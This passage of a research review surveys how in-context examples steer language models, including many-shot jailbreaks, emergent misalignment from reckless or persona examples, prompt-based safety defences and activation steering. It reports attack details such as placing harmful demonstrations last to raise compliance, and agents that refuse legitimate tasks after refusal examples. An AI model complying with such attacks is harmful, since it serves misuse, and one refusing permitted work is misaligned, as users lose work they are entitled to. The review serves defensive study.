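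Afonin and colleagues did find broad misalignment in Qwen, so a model's family doesn't reliably predict how it will respond. Training seems to matter a good deal. Claude Haiku 4.5 also resisted the biographical examples, which Berczi and colleagues tentatively attribute to how Anthropic trains Claude's character. The models in these experiments are no longer the strongest available in late 2026, and a developer would have to test a newer one directly.

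### Two dose curves

The biographical facts produced the S-shaped dose curve that the belief-dynamics formula predicts. How often Llama identified as Hitler rose slowly at first, then quickly around six facts, and then stayed near 100%. Bigelow and colleagues had found similar curves for other personas. The regular pattern across nine personas and thirteen models is better evidence that the rise is S-shaped than any single curve, which is easy to fit.

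Reckless financial advice produced a different curve in Gemini. The table shows the share of coherent answers that were broadly misaligned.

| Number of demonstrations | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless finance | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| False beliefs | 3.3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

The finance effect was already at its strongest with two examples and fell steeply after eight. The false-belief effect levelled off at about four examples and showed no clear trend after that. The effect of documents stayed at or near zero throughout.

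The two-concept formula can't produce the fall in the finance curve, but adding a third concept could. Two bad answers might suggest a reckless adviser, while 64 might suggest someone trying to make an assistant misbehave, and safety training has taught the model to resist such attempts. Liu and colleagues report that refusals rose in the longer prompts, as we would expect if this explanation were right. The concept that emerges later would then make the model safer, the opposite of what happens in the firm's medical example.

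With 64 examples, the rate of misaligned answers was still 7.8%, while a prompt with no examples would have given about zero. So the fall isn't a backfire, even for someone who wants misaligned answers.

Liu and colleagues warn that all these figures come from one set of examples, so the composition or length of the longer prompts could have caused the fall. The two curves also show different things, since Berczi and colleagues counted how often a model claimed an identity, while Liu and colleagues counted harmful answers. Even for a single persona, how often a model claims the identity does not always match how harmful its answers are. GPT-4.1, for example, identified as Hitler about 90% of the time but lost far less alignment than Llama. Repeating the finance test with many sets of examples, and recording both refusals and misaligned answers at each length, would show whether a third concept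 is needed.

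## Safety experiments: adding examples of good conduct

If reckless examples can make a model reckless, examples of good conduct might make it more careful. A developer can add examples of helpful answers to ordinary requests, or of refusals of harmful ones. Both kinds often make a model safer, but both have also had the opposite effect. Refusals can also teach a model to turn down requests it should accept.

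### Three examples beside a safety instruction

In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of the examples depends on the instruction they accompany. They wrote two system prompts. The role prompt began "You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant". The task prompt described the model's task as giving helpful, accurate and safe responses. They added to each prompt either three ordinary examples, such as a correct answer about the capital of France, or three refusals, such as declining to help someone break into an account.

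They then sent the models harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safety training. AdvBench, one of their four test sets, has 520 harmful requests, and they applied six jailbreaks to each, making 3,120. Another model judged whether each response was safe. The table shows the percentage of safe responses on AdvBench with each prompt alone, followed by the change in percentage points when the examples were added.

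| Model | Role prompt alone | Change with ordinary examples | Change with refusals | Task prompt alone | Change with ordinary examples | Change with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 94.9% | +4.3 | +3.9 | 96.0% | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | +1.0 | −1.9 | 93.1% | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 95.5% | −0.4 | +2.2 | 92.7% | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 94.6% | +0.6 | +4.5 | 96.5% | −21.2 | −13.6 |
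| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 90.8% | −5.0 | −13.2 | 77.4% | −4.9 | −15.9 |

Safety fell in eight of the ten comparisons with the task prompt, by up to 21.2 points, and in four with the role prompt. Changes of less than about a point could be due to chance, but most of the falls were much larger.

A developer could easily miss these backfires, because only two of the ten combinations of task prompt and examples did worse than no system prompt. Qwen3-8B, for example, gave safe responses 75.6% of the time with no system prompt, 93.1% with the task prompt, and 82.4% with both the task prompt and the refusals. Wang and colleagues didn't test the examples without an instruction, so it's unclear whether the harm depends on combining the two.

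### Are the effects opposite?

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen a role prompt and weaken a task prompt. Their averages support this, but they calculated the two averages differently. The task average includes the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, which did badly with examples under both prompts, while the role average leaves it out. The table gives the average change in percentage points on AdvBench.

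| Models included | Role, ordinary examples | Role, refusals | Task, ordinary examples | Task, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | +2.0 | +2.2 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| All five | +0.1 | −0.9 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| All but the reasoning version | +1.4 | +2.2 | −7.0 | −6.9 |

The reported +2.0 appears only if Llama-2 is also left out. With all five models included, the examples had almost no average effect on the role prompt. Over all four test sets, the average role effect was −0.6 points for ordinary examples and −0.9 for refusals. The average task effects over the four sets were also smaller, at −3.0 and −4.0, and the task effects varied widely between models and test sets.

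Examples therefore did more damage with the task prompt than with the role prompt, but the evidence doesn't show that they helped with one and hurt with the other. Even the difference in damage was measured with only one wording of each prompt. The role prompt also includes an instruction to refuse harmful requests, so the two prompts are more alike than their names suggest.

The models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Llama-2 and Qwen-7B date from 2023. Without Qwen-7B, the average effect of ordinary examples on the task prompt would shrink from −6.6 to about −3 points. With the role prompt, the models that didn't reason first already responded safely 94.6% to 98.8% of the time, so examples could add at most about one to five points.

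### The attention-dilution argument

Wang and colleagues explain the harm to the task prompt by attention dilution. A model's attention gives each token in the prompt a score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The share of attention that goes to the instruction is

share = Σ exp(sᵢ) over the instruction's tokens / Σ exp(sⱼ) over all tokens

Examples add terms to the denominator, so the share falls if the existing scores stay the same. Wang and colleagues argue that the model then follows the instruction less well.

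The arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally to the role prompt, which is about as long. For the role prompt they instead use Bayes' rule to argue that examples of safe behaviour are evidence for a safe role. But refusals would be equally good evidence for a safe task. The theory predicts opposite effects only because it applies a different argument to each prompt.

A smaller share of attention also doesn't necessarily change the answer, and the study didn't measure attention. Wang and colleagues found that refusals did more harm than ordinary examples and attribute this to the refusals being longer, but the one refusal they print is slightly shorter than the one ordinary example. When the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B is excluded, the two kinds of example did equal harm.

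One experiment is hard to reconcile with attention dilution as a general rule. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) studied seven models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as an email account or a bank's payment system. A system prompt told each agent to put safety first and refuse harmful requests. All seven models behaved more safely when a harmful request came after 20 completed ordinary tasks than when it came first. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of safe behaviour rose from 14.8% to 87.4%, though Qwen3.5-9B's rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Twenty tasks take up far more of the prompt than three short examples. The harmful requests did not use a jailbreak, so dilution could still matter when a request is disguised.

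### Mixing harmless and harmful compliance

A helpful answer to an ordinary question is good conduct, but it also fits the rule "do whatever the user asks". A model that inferred that rule would become more willing to help with harmful requests. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested this by mixing examples of the assistant helping with harmless requests with examples of it helping with harmful ones. The examples appeared as earlier turns of the conversation, and the last message was one of 1,404 new harmful requests.

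They compared three hypotheses about what the model learns:

- **Total count:** only the number of times the assistant complied matters. If the total stays fixed, exchanging harmless examples for harmful ones should change nothing.
- **Harmful count:** only the harmful examples matter, because the model already helps with harmless requests. Adding harmless examples should change nothing.
- **Joint count:** both kinds matter. Harmless examples may raise compliance with harmful requests, which Dai and Patel call amplification, or lower it, which they call dilution. (This dilution is a change in behaviour and has nothing to do with attention.)

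The total-count hypothesis failed clearly in three of the four models. Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B generally complied more often as the harmful share of the examples rose, whatever the total number of examples. GPT-OSS-20B hardly responded to examples. Dai and Patel reject the hypothesis for that model too, but the evidence is weaker. When the harmless examples were rewrites of the harmful requests with the same sentence structure, there was no significant difference at any total.

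To decide between the other two hypotheses, they held the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of harmless ones. They then fitted the formula

log-odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ log(H + 1) + β₂ log(B + 1)

where H is the number of harmful examples and B the number of harmless ones. If only harmful examples matter, β₂ is zero. A positive β₂ means amplification and a negative one means dilution. Going from no harmless examples to 31 multiplies the odds of complying by 32 to the power β₂, assuming natural logarithms.

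| Model | β₂ | Odds multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | 0.54 | Dilution |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | 0.50 | Dilution |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | 0.96 | No significant effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 | Slight amplification |

If Gemma would otherwise comply with half of the harmful requests, 31 harmless examples would reduce that to a third. The amplification in GPT-OSS-20B is very small by comparison and would raise a compliance rate of 10% to about 11%.

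In the Llama and Gemma tests, the harmless examples came first, so the harmful ones stayed right next to the final request. Greater distance from the request therefore does not fully explain the dilution.

In Llama, the harmless examples could more than cancel the effect of the harmful ones. With no examples, Llama complied with 33.8% of the harmful requests. After 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, it complied 10.5 percentage points less often, even though the assistant complied in all 64 examples, so for an attacker the examples backfired in the strict sense.

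Dai and Patel suggest that the harmless examples reinforce a "helpful and harmless" persona. Contrast could also explain the result, because a harmful request may stand out more after dozens of innocent ones. Their experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

However, harmless examples don't always protect a model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that when the prompt included a hostile instruction, long runs of harmless questions and answers weakened the safety of Llama models at least as much as harmful ones did.

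### The effect of preference training

The developers of OLMo released copies of the model from successive stages of training, so Dai and Patel could look for the stage at which harmless examples stopped encouraging harmful compliance. The first copy, which had been trained to imitate example answers, showed clear amplification. Its β₂ was +0.092, which by the formula means that 31 harmless examples would raise the odds of harmful compliance by almost 40%.

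The next stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. After this stage, β₂ was −0.011 and no longer significantly different from zero. A final stage of reinforcement learning lowered harmful compliance overall but left β₂ almost unchanged.

One interpretation is that imitation taught the model to be cooperative in general, and the preference stage then taught it to treat harmful requests separately. A model that learns to reject some answers in favour of others has more opportunity to learn where helpfulness should stop. But the preference stage brought new data as well as a new method, and either could be responsible. Dai and Patel call the preference stage critical based on only one model family, since few developers publish intermediate copies of their models. In OLMo, preference training removed the harmful effect of harmless examples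 but did not make them protective, which they were in Llama and Gemma.

### Order and copied openings

Dai and Patel also varied the order of 32 harmless and 32 harmful examples. Models complied with harmful requests most often when all the harmful examples came last, which is consistent with the recency bias in label experiments. The gap in compliance between the most and least harmful orderings was about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Placing the harmful examples in the middle had almost the same effect as placing them at the start, so the examples nearest the final request mattered most.

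Without any examples, Gemma complied with 22.4% of harmful requests. Adding 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples more than doubled that rate, to 51.1%, when the harmful ones came last. In the other orders, the rate was between 22% and 32%.

In another test, every example response began with the same words, either "Answer:" or a cheerful promise to help. Llama began 86.9% of its refusals with "Answer:", so it had learned the layout of the examples without learning to comply. The gap between copying the opening and complying was largest with the mostly harmless mixture, where Llama used the opening about nine times in ten but complied less often than with no examples.

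Unlike Llama, Gemma used the cheerful opening in 52.1% of the responses in which it complied but in only 0.1% of its refusals. Refusing seemed to override everything else it had learned from the examples. A developer who judges whether examples are working by how closely the output resembles them would draw the wrong conclusion about Llama but not about Gemma.

The cheerful opening also raised harmful compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo and lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel suspect that Gemma treated the phrase as suspicious, but they didn't test this.

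### Refusals as examples

Showing a model examples of refusals seems a more direct way to make it safe than showing it examples of harmless help. Sun and colleagues compared the two in their agents. In one condition, the agent first completed up to 20 ordinary tasks. In the other, its history contained up to 20 harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal that the researchers wrote.

On their own set of 400 harmful tasks, refusals worked better. After 20 refusals, the seven models behaved safely 90% to 99% of the time, compared with 58% to 92% after 20 ordinary tasks. The results were less consistent on AgentHarm, an existing set of 176 harmful tasks. The table shows the percentage of safe behaviour on AgentHarm before and after each kind of history.

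| Model | 20 ordinary tasks | 20 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 → 78 | 35 → 94 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27 → 74 | 27 → 92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61 → 81 | 61 → 73 |
| Qwen3-30B | 63 → 85 | 63 → 22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65 → 74 | 66 → 82 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 73 → 81 | 74 → 64 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 76 → 88 | 74 → 81 |

The example refusals made Qwen3-30B behave unsafely on about 72 more of the 176 tasks, far too many to be chance. Gemma-4-4B behaved unsafely on about 18 more, though that result is less certain. Sun and colleagues think the refusals may have confused these models because they were unlike anything the models would write. But the same method raised Qwen3-30B's score above 90% on the other test, so this explanation holds only if the confusion depends on the kind of harmful task. The cause is still unknown, and a developer who had run only the first test would have had no warning of the unsafe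 behaviour.

Examples of ordinary tasks raised safety in every model on both tests, although they contained nothing about safety. The agent's conduct in those tasks seems to have mattered less than the requests. When Sun and colleagues kept the requests but replaced the agent's replies with a short agreeable sentence, safety still rose in all seven models.

Some of that rise may be spurious, because the agreeable sentences taught agents to reply in words instead of using their tools, and an agent that uses no tools can do little harm. With these sentences as examples, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary tool-using tasks fell from 79% to 50%. Examples of tasks the agent had actually completed left accuracy about the same on average, so their benefit needs another explanation. Sun and colleagues propose that a run of ordinary tasks brings out a more careful "agent persona", though they didn't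 test for one directly.

### Where to put a refusal

A single example of a refusal can have a large effect if it is in the right place in the prompt. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with 32 examples of complying with harmful requests, followed by a new harmful request. The attack succeeded 63.5% of the time. The researchers then added one example of a refusal at different points in the prompt.

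| Position of the refusal | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the final request | 4.2% |

An older defence that inserts ten safety examples lowered the rate only to 55.0%, so position mattered more than number.

Adding an example refusal after the user's request barely changed the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems (78.1% without the refusal and 77.8% with it). This suggests that the example does not work simply by distracting the model from the request, since distraction should also make its answers to harmless questions worse.

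Chen and colleagues compare each example to a small training step. In their account, harmful examples push the model's activations one way, a refusal pushes them back, and the effects add up. Because addition doesn't depend on order, this account can't by itself explain why the same refusal had almost no effect at the start but a large effect at the end.

Choosing example refusals to suit the attack may also help. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a system that searches a large collection for safety examples similar to the incoming request. Adding even a few of these examples greatly reduced the success of simulated attacks.

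### Refusals of harmless requests

Examples that show only refusals fit the rule "refuse everything", just as demonstrations that only admit ignorance fit the rule "always admit ignorance". Sun and colleagues tested whether agents would overgeneralise in this way by giving them legitimate tasks after the refusals. With 20 refusals in its history, Llama-3.1-8B turned down 14.8% of these tasks, up from none. Llama-3.3-70B's rate rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Qwen3-30B, the model that refusals had made least safe on AgentHarm, also became the least overcautious, refusing less than 1% of the legitimate tasks.

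Examples of refusals also made some agents worse at the legitimate tasks they attempted. Llama-3.1-8B lost 20 points on one test of tool use. These are off-target effects for a developer who wanted only to prevent harm, and they could easily outweigh the benefit in a service where almost every request is legitimate.

The single refusal example in Chen and colleagues' experiment increased mistaken refusals far less. On two sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, Llama's rate of mistaken refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and from 8.0% to 8.4%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate doubled on one set, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%. Fewer refusal examples may do less damage, but the two studies don't test this directly because they used different models and tasks.

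Real refusals earlier in a conversation can make a model either more or less likely to refuse later requests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) asked nine commercial models for mildly sensitive opinions, such as which institution of a certain type deserved a particular criticism. Claude Opus 5 had refused each of the 60 questions at least once in four earlier attempts, so they were near the limit of what it would answer. In one condition, the model had first refused an extreme request on an unrelated topic.

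That earlier refusal significantly lowered the rate of answering in five models, by 12 to 31 points. In Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.5, it raised the rate by 17 and 11 points. Jordan suggests a contrast effect, in which the Opus models treated the mild question as reasonable because it followed an extreme one. The other five seem to have followed the refusal as a precedent.

A good answer could discourage later answers just as much. All nine models answered the opinion question less often, by 4 to 35 points, after first answering a harmless factual question on the same topic. The drop was significant in seven of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 0.7%. The factual answer may have led the models to keep to facts and avoid giving opinions. Jordan didn't test this explanation by starting with a harmless opinion instead.

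This result is also relevant to Dai and Patel's experiment, in which harmless examples reduced Llama's and Gemma's compliance with harmful requests. Dai and Patel did not then test the models on harmless requests, so the models may have become better at recognising harm or more reluctant in general. Testing both mild and harmful requests after the same mixtures of examples would show which.

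## Steerability benchmarks: how often steering fails or reverses

Example refusals made some agents safer and others less safe, so a result from one model on one test is weak evidence of how often examples backfire. Steerability benchmarks are more useful because they apply one method to several models and many behaviours. However, few of them use demonstrations, and most were designed to compare methods rather than to count reversals.

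### The steerability index

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measured how far a prompt could move six models on 32 traits, such as agreeableness and the belief that the ends justify the means. To make a model more conscientious, they put statements such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work" in the system prompt, under the line "You abide by the following principles". They then asked the model whether it would make other statements about the same trait, and recorded whether it preferred "yes" or "no". They also steered each model the opposite way, with statements that reject the trait.

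A model's profile is an estimate of how often its answers fit the trait, spread over a range of values because the number of questions is limited. The Wasserstein distance W between two profiles is how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one into the other. The index for k statements in favour of a trait is

γₖ⁺ = [W(p, p̂⁺) − W(pₖ⁺, p̂⁺)] / W(p̂⁺, p̂⁻)

Here p is the profile without any statements, and pₖ⁺ is the profile with them. The extreme profiles are p̂⁺, for a model whose every answer fits the trait, and p̂⁻, for one whose every answer contradicts it. The index for steering away from the trait measures distances to p̂⁻ instead.

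For a small case, reduce each profile to a single rate. A model's answers fit a trait 70% of the time, and the extremes are 100% and 0%. If two statements raise the rate to 85%, the index is

(0.30 − 0.15) / 1 = +0.15

If they lower it to 60%, the index is (0.30 − 0.40) / 1 = −0.10. The index always lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means the model moved the wrong way. In this simplified case, the index equals the signed effect.

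Miehling and colleagues don't report how many values were negative, and they show the index for individual traits only as curves, so their paper gives no exact count by model and number of statements. Their table of averages covers four groups of traits with a single statement in the prompt. All 24 averages for steering towards a trait are positive, from 0.01 to 0.42. The lowest, for risk-related traits in two of the models, are close enough to zero that some individual traits could have moved the wrong way. (The table also contains minus signs, but these mark steering away from a trait, not backfires.)

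More statements generally moved a model further, but Phi-3-medium's index rose and fell noticeably on some traits. Miehling and colleagues suggest that a model trained to resist long runs of harmful examples might also resist a long list of principles.

These results are mainly of historical interest, since all six models date from 2024 or earlier. They are also only indirect evidence about examples, because a principle describes what the model should value without showing it an answer.

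### Asymmetry between directions

Miehling and colleagues found that models were usually easier to steer away from a trait than towards it. With one steering statement, Llama-3-8B moved by an average of 0.22 towards the traits and 0.56 away from them. Much of this difference may come from where the model started. Its answers already fitted the 32 traits about 75% of the time on average, so it could move only about 0.25 towards them but 0.75 away. As a share of the possible movement, it moved nearly nine-tenths of the way towards the traits and three-quarters of the way away from them, so by this measure it was easier to steer towards them. This comparison is rough because the two sets of averages weight the traits differently, and the result doesn't hold for every model. Granite-7B made about 15% of the possible movement towards the traits and 24% of the possible movement away, so it was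 still easier to steer away from them.

Miehling and colleagues describe the index as relative to the room left for steering, but their formula divides by the full range between the extremes. A high starting rate therefore limits the index just as it limits the signed effect.

A fairer test starts from a rate near 50%, which can move equally far in either direction. Blandfort and colleagues asked models to choose which of two groups of people to save from death, varying the size of the groups and traits such as age and wealth. For each choice, they added a cue in favour of one group, then the same cue in favour of the other. In 44% of the cases where a model had no detectable preference beforehand, the two cues had significantly different effects. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast showed no clear preference between men and women. Telling it that it was male changed nothing, but telling it that it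 was female made it save women 99% of the time. On BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, the two cues had significantly different effects in 39% of such cases.

A model's starting preference also does not reliably predict which direction it will be easier to steer. On BBQ, models with stronger preferences were easier to push away from them, while on the life-saving choices they were easier to push further in the same direction. On the life-saving choices, backfires made up 26% of significant effects when a cue opposed the model's existing preference and 13% when it supported it. A developer trying to correct a bias therefore faces a higher risk of backfire than one trying to reinforce it.

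Steering a model by changing its activations can also work better for some traits than others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) measured 53 traits in two open models. In one model, steering toward hyperbole raised the hyperbole score by 42 points, but steering toward respectfulness lowered the respectfulness score by 1.6. The model was already respectful, so that score may just have had little room to rise.

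### How often three examples backfired

Blandfort and colleagues tested seven cues, one of which was a set of three demonstrations, so their experiment directly measures how often examples backfire. In the life-saving test, the examples were earlier turns of the conversation, and in each one the assistant saved the favoured group even though it was smaller. The models came from five families and included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with and without reasoning. The table shows how many of the statistically significant effects were in the wrong direction.

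| Cue | Life-saving choices | Stereotype questions (BBQ) |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play as a member of the group | 5.0% | 27.8% |
| Emotional appeal | 8.1% | 20.7% |
| Three examples | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| The user's stated preference | 10.1% | 7.8% |
| A survey result | 30.9% | 1.8% |
| "A helpful and thoughtful AI assistant would …" | 31.4% | 14.3% |
| Something the user vaguely remembers hearing | 37.5% | 21.2% |

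Examples were among the safer cues on both tests. The 9.0% is 7 of the 78 significant effects, out of 100 tested. On a third benchmark, which used everyday dilemmas and named a value such as honesty instead of a group, no example set backfired significantly. Role-play was the only cue that did, and it did so once.

Models varied widely around these averages. Without reasoning, 75% of GPT-5.2's significant effects on the life-saving choices were backfires, counting all seven cues, while DeepSeek V3.2 had almost none. For examples alone, two of GPT-5.2's five significant effects were backfires without reasoning, and none of five were with reasoning. Reasoning also more than tripled the effect of examples in log-odds across the models on both tests. In their reasoning traces, the models often treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule.

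In one reversal, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both tended to save poor people over rich people, but examples favouring either group made them save the rich more often. Every example also showed the smaller group being saved, so the models may have followed the rule "save the smaller group". Because the test balanced the group sizes, a model following this rule would save the poor and the rich equally often, and its tendency to save the poor would shrink whichever group the examples favoured. Blandfort and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they did find that examples could make models choose the larger group much less often.

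The figures for examples exclude invalid answers. When Qwen3-235B reasoned first and saw examples that favoured the rich, 61% of its answers were invalid, so its results are less reliable than the other models'.

### Prompting against activation steering

If prompts can have the opposite of their intended effect, a developer with access to a model's weights might prefer to steer its activations directly. Recent benchmarks compare steering with prompting, usually with a written instruction as the prompt.

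Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, also tested examples. They divided each target into three levels of detail. A broad target might be to sound enthusiastic, a narrower one to use celebratory emphasis, and an exact one to include the word "hooray". They steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and used GPT-4.1-mini to rate how well each answer expressed the target, from 0 to 4. The table averages these scores over the three models and three kinds of target (language, personality and sentiment).

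| Method | Broad | Narrower | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Instruction | 2.57 | 2.83 | 2.66 |
| Instruction and three examples | 2.82 | 3.15 | 2.90 |
| DiffMean (a vector from average activations) | 2.78 | 2.74 | 0.12 |
| RePS (a vector trained on preferred answers) | 2.97 | 2.84 | 1.40 |

RePS was slightly better than either prompt at broad targets, but activation steering mostly failed when the target was a particular word. This may be because a vector can shift a general tendency but can't easily specify an exact string.

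Adding examples to an instruction raised the average score at every level, but lowered the score in 5 of the 27 combinations of model, kind of target and level. Even then, the score never fell below what the model achieved with no steering. Four of the five falls were in Gemma-2-9B, one was in Qwen-2.5-7B, and none was in Llama-3.1-8B. The largest fall was 0.21 points, while the largest gain was 0.97, so some of the falls may be due to chance. In a separate test with up to 16 examples, adding more sometimes made results worse for exact targets. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra examples introduced accidental wording for the model to copy.

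The target's content matters as well as its level of detail. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared a one-line role instruction with activation steering on 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Target | Prompting | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |
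| Archetypes, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |

Prompting worked much better than activation steering where the model needed particular knowledge, such as the details of a scientist's life, and slightly worse on general dispositions. With activation steering, answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 with prompting. Bas and Novak averaged over a wide range of steering strengths, which may include some that nobody would use in practice. They tested only one layer of the model and didn't measure factual accuracy.

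Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured the accuracy of two Llama models on 171 multiple-choice questions while trying to steer the answers toward 14 styles, such as funny, empathetic and concise. They compared a simple instruction with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that adjusts features inside the model.

| Method | Style score, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Style score, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
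|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.78 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 85.5% |
| Instruction | 2.98 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 79.0% |

The instruction did not reduce accuracy, while Auto Steer reduced it by 18 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting has the best overall balance, but in the larger model the instruction had almost no effect, raising the style score by only 0.02. Adding the instruction to Auto Steer raised the style score in the smaller model but lowered it by 0.24 in the larger one, so prompts and activation steering can interfere with each other.

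Auto Steer reduced accuracy most for styles that don't suit an exam. Using it to request humour cut the smaller model's accuracy to 32%. Part of the loss may be due to formatting, because answers without the required tag counted as wrong, though Sprejer and colleagues say such answers were usually incoherent. They tested only the tool's default strength, and a weaker setting might have reduced accuracy less.

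Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose the steering strength that changed behaviour most within a fixed limit on lost accuracy. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the chosen settings still worked and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. Activation steering can therefore change behaviour with fairly little loss of accuracy, but even settings that passed could damage abilities outside the three tests Raj used to choose them.

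The broadest recent comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), evaluated 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models with 15 measures, including language quality, knowledge and safety. No activation method expressed the target more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports better results for activation steering, with newer methods rivalling prompting on some tests of concepts and personas. But results can depend on how much incoherence the comparison allows. One method scored 97.4 for adopting personas in Llama-3.1-8B when coherence could fall to 80 out of 100. When its answers had to be as coherent as prompted ones, it scored 44.5, compared with 95.7 for prompting.

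Most of the winning prompts were instructions, so these results don't show that examples are safe. They do suggest that a developer whose examples backfire should try a written instruction before changing the model's activations.

### How often examples reverse

No study has measured how often examples backfire in general use. The table collects one figure from each study that permits a count.

| Study | Unit counted | Number of units | Share reversed | Models |
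|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liang and colleagues | Model and test, with worked solutions | 10 | 100% | Five reasoning models |
| Pushkin and colleagues | Model, with its best number of worked solutions | 3 | 67% | Three with 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Model, safety prompt and kind of example | 20 | 60% | Four with 7 to 8 billion, one of them in two modes |
| Sun and colleagues | Model, after 20 example refusals | 7 | 29% | Seven with 4 to 70 billion |
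| Xu and colleagues | Model, kind of target and level of detail | 27 | 19% | Three with 7 to 9 billion |
| Temkit | Model, item and history of verdicts | About 8,000 | 15% changed, in either direction | Twelve |
| Blandfort and colleagues | Significant effect of three examples on life-saving choices | 78 | 9% | Five families, including GPT-5.2 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Mathematics question | 1,319 | 7% | Llama-3.1-8B |
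| Guo and colleagues | Model, classification task and reasoning mode | 20 | 5% | GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B |

The combined reversal rate depends on which studies are included. Leaving out Temkit and Cheng and colleagues, whose units are single items, gives 39 reversals in 165 comparisons, or 24%. Adding the 52 significant effects of examples on BBQ from Blandfort and colleagues, none of which backfired, lowers the rate to 18%.

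The shares also measure different things. Most rows count any fall, however small, and chance alone would produce a fall in about half of such comparisons if examples had no effect. The 60% for safety prompts is therefore not surprising as a count, and the evidence of harm comes from the size of the falls. Blandfort and colleagues counted only significant effects, which removes most small random changes but also leaves out every case where examples did nothing.

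Counting individual questions makes reversals look common even when gains cancel them out, as in Cheng and colleagues' test. The same problem affects activation steering. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that 29% to 43% of inputs moved the wrong way, rising to about half on the data sets that were hardest to steer. A push in a random direction would move about half the inputs the wrong way, so the baseline for these figures is 50%.

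The baselines differ too. Wang, Liang and colleagues compared giving the model worked solutions to giving it no examples, whereas Xu and colleagues compared an instruction plus examples to the instruction alone.

Researchers also choose their tasks, often because they suspect a problem. Jailbreaks and competition mathematics don't represent the usual ways people use examples. A surprising reversal is easier to publish than another demonstration that examples help, so reversals are probably overrepresented in the literature. The choice of which result to report also matters, since the row for Sun and colleagues uses the test on which refusals did worst.

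A developer can learn more from the separate rows than from any average. Someone sorting texts into categories can expect examples to help in most cases, while someone giving worked solutions to a reasoning model can expect them to do harm. These expectations may not hold for the newest systems, because at least five of the nine rows come entirely from open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and none covers the strongest models of late 2026. Backfires could become more or less common in newer models. Reasoning eliminated the backfires that examples caused in GPT-5.2 on the life-saving choices, but the highest share in the table comes from reasoning models.

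## How to test a set of examples before relying on it

Published reversal rates describe other people's prompts and models, so a developer has to test their own. Running the finished prompt with and without its examples shows whether the examples backfire. The developer still has to find out why, because the remedy is different when the model copies the examples' format than when the choice of questions misleads it.

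### Six versions of one prompt

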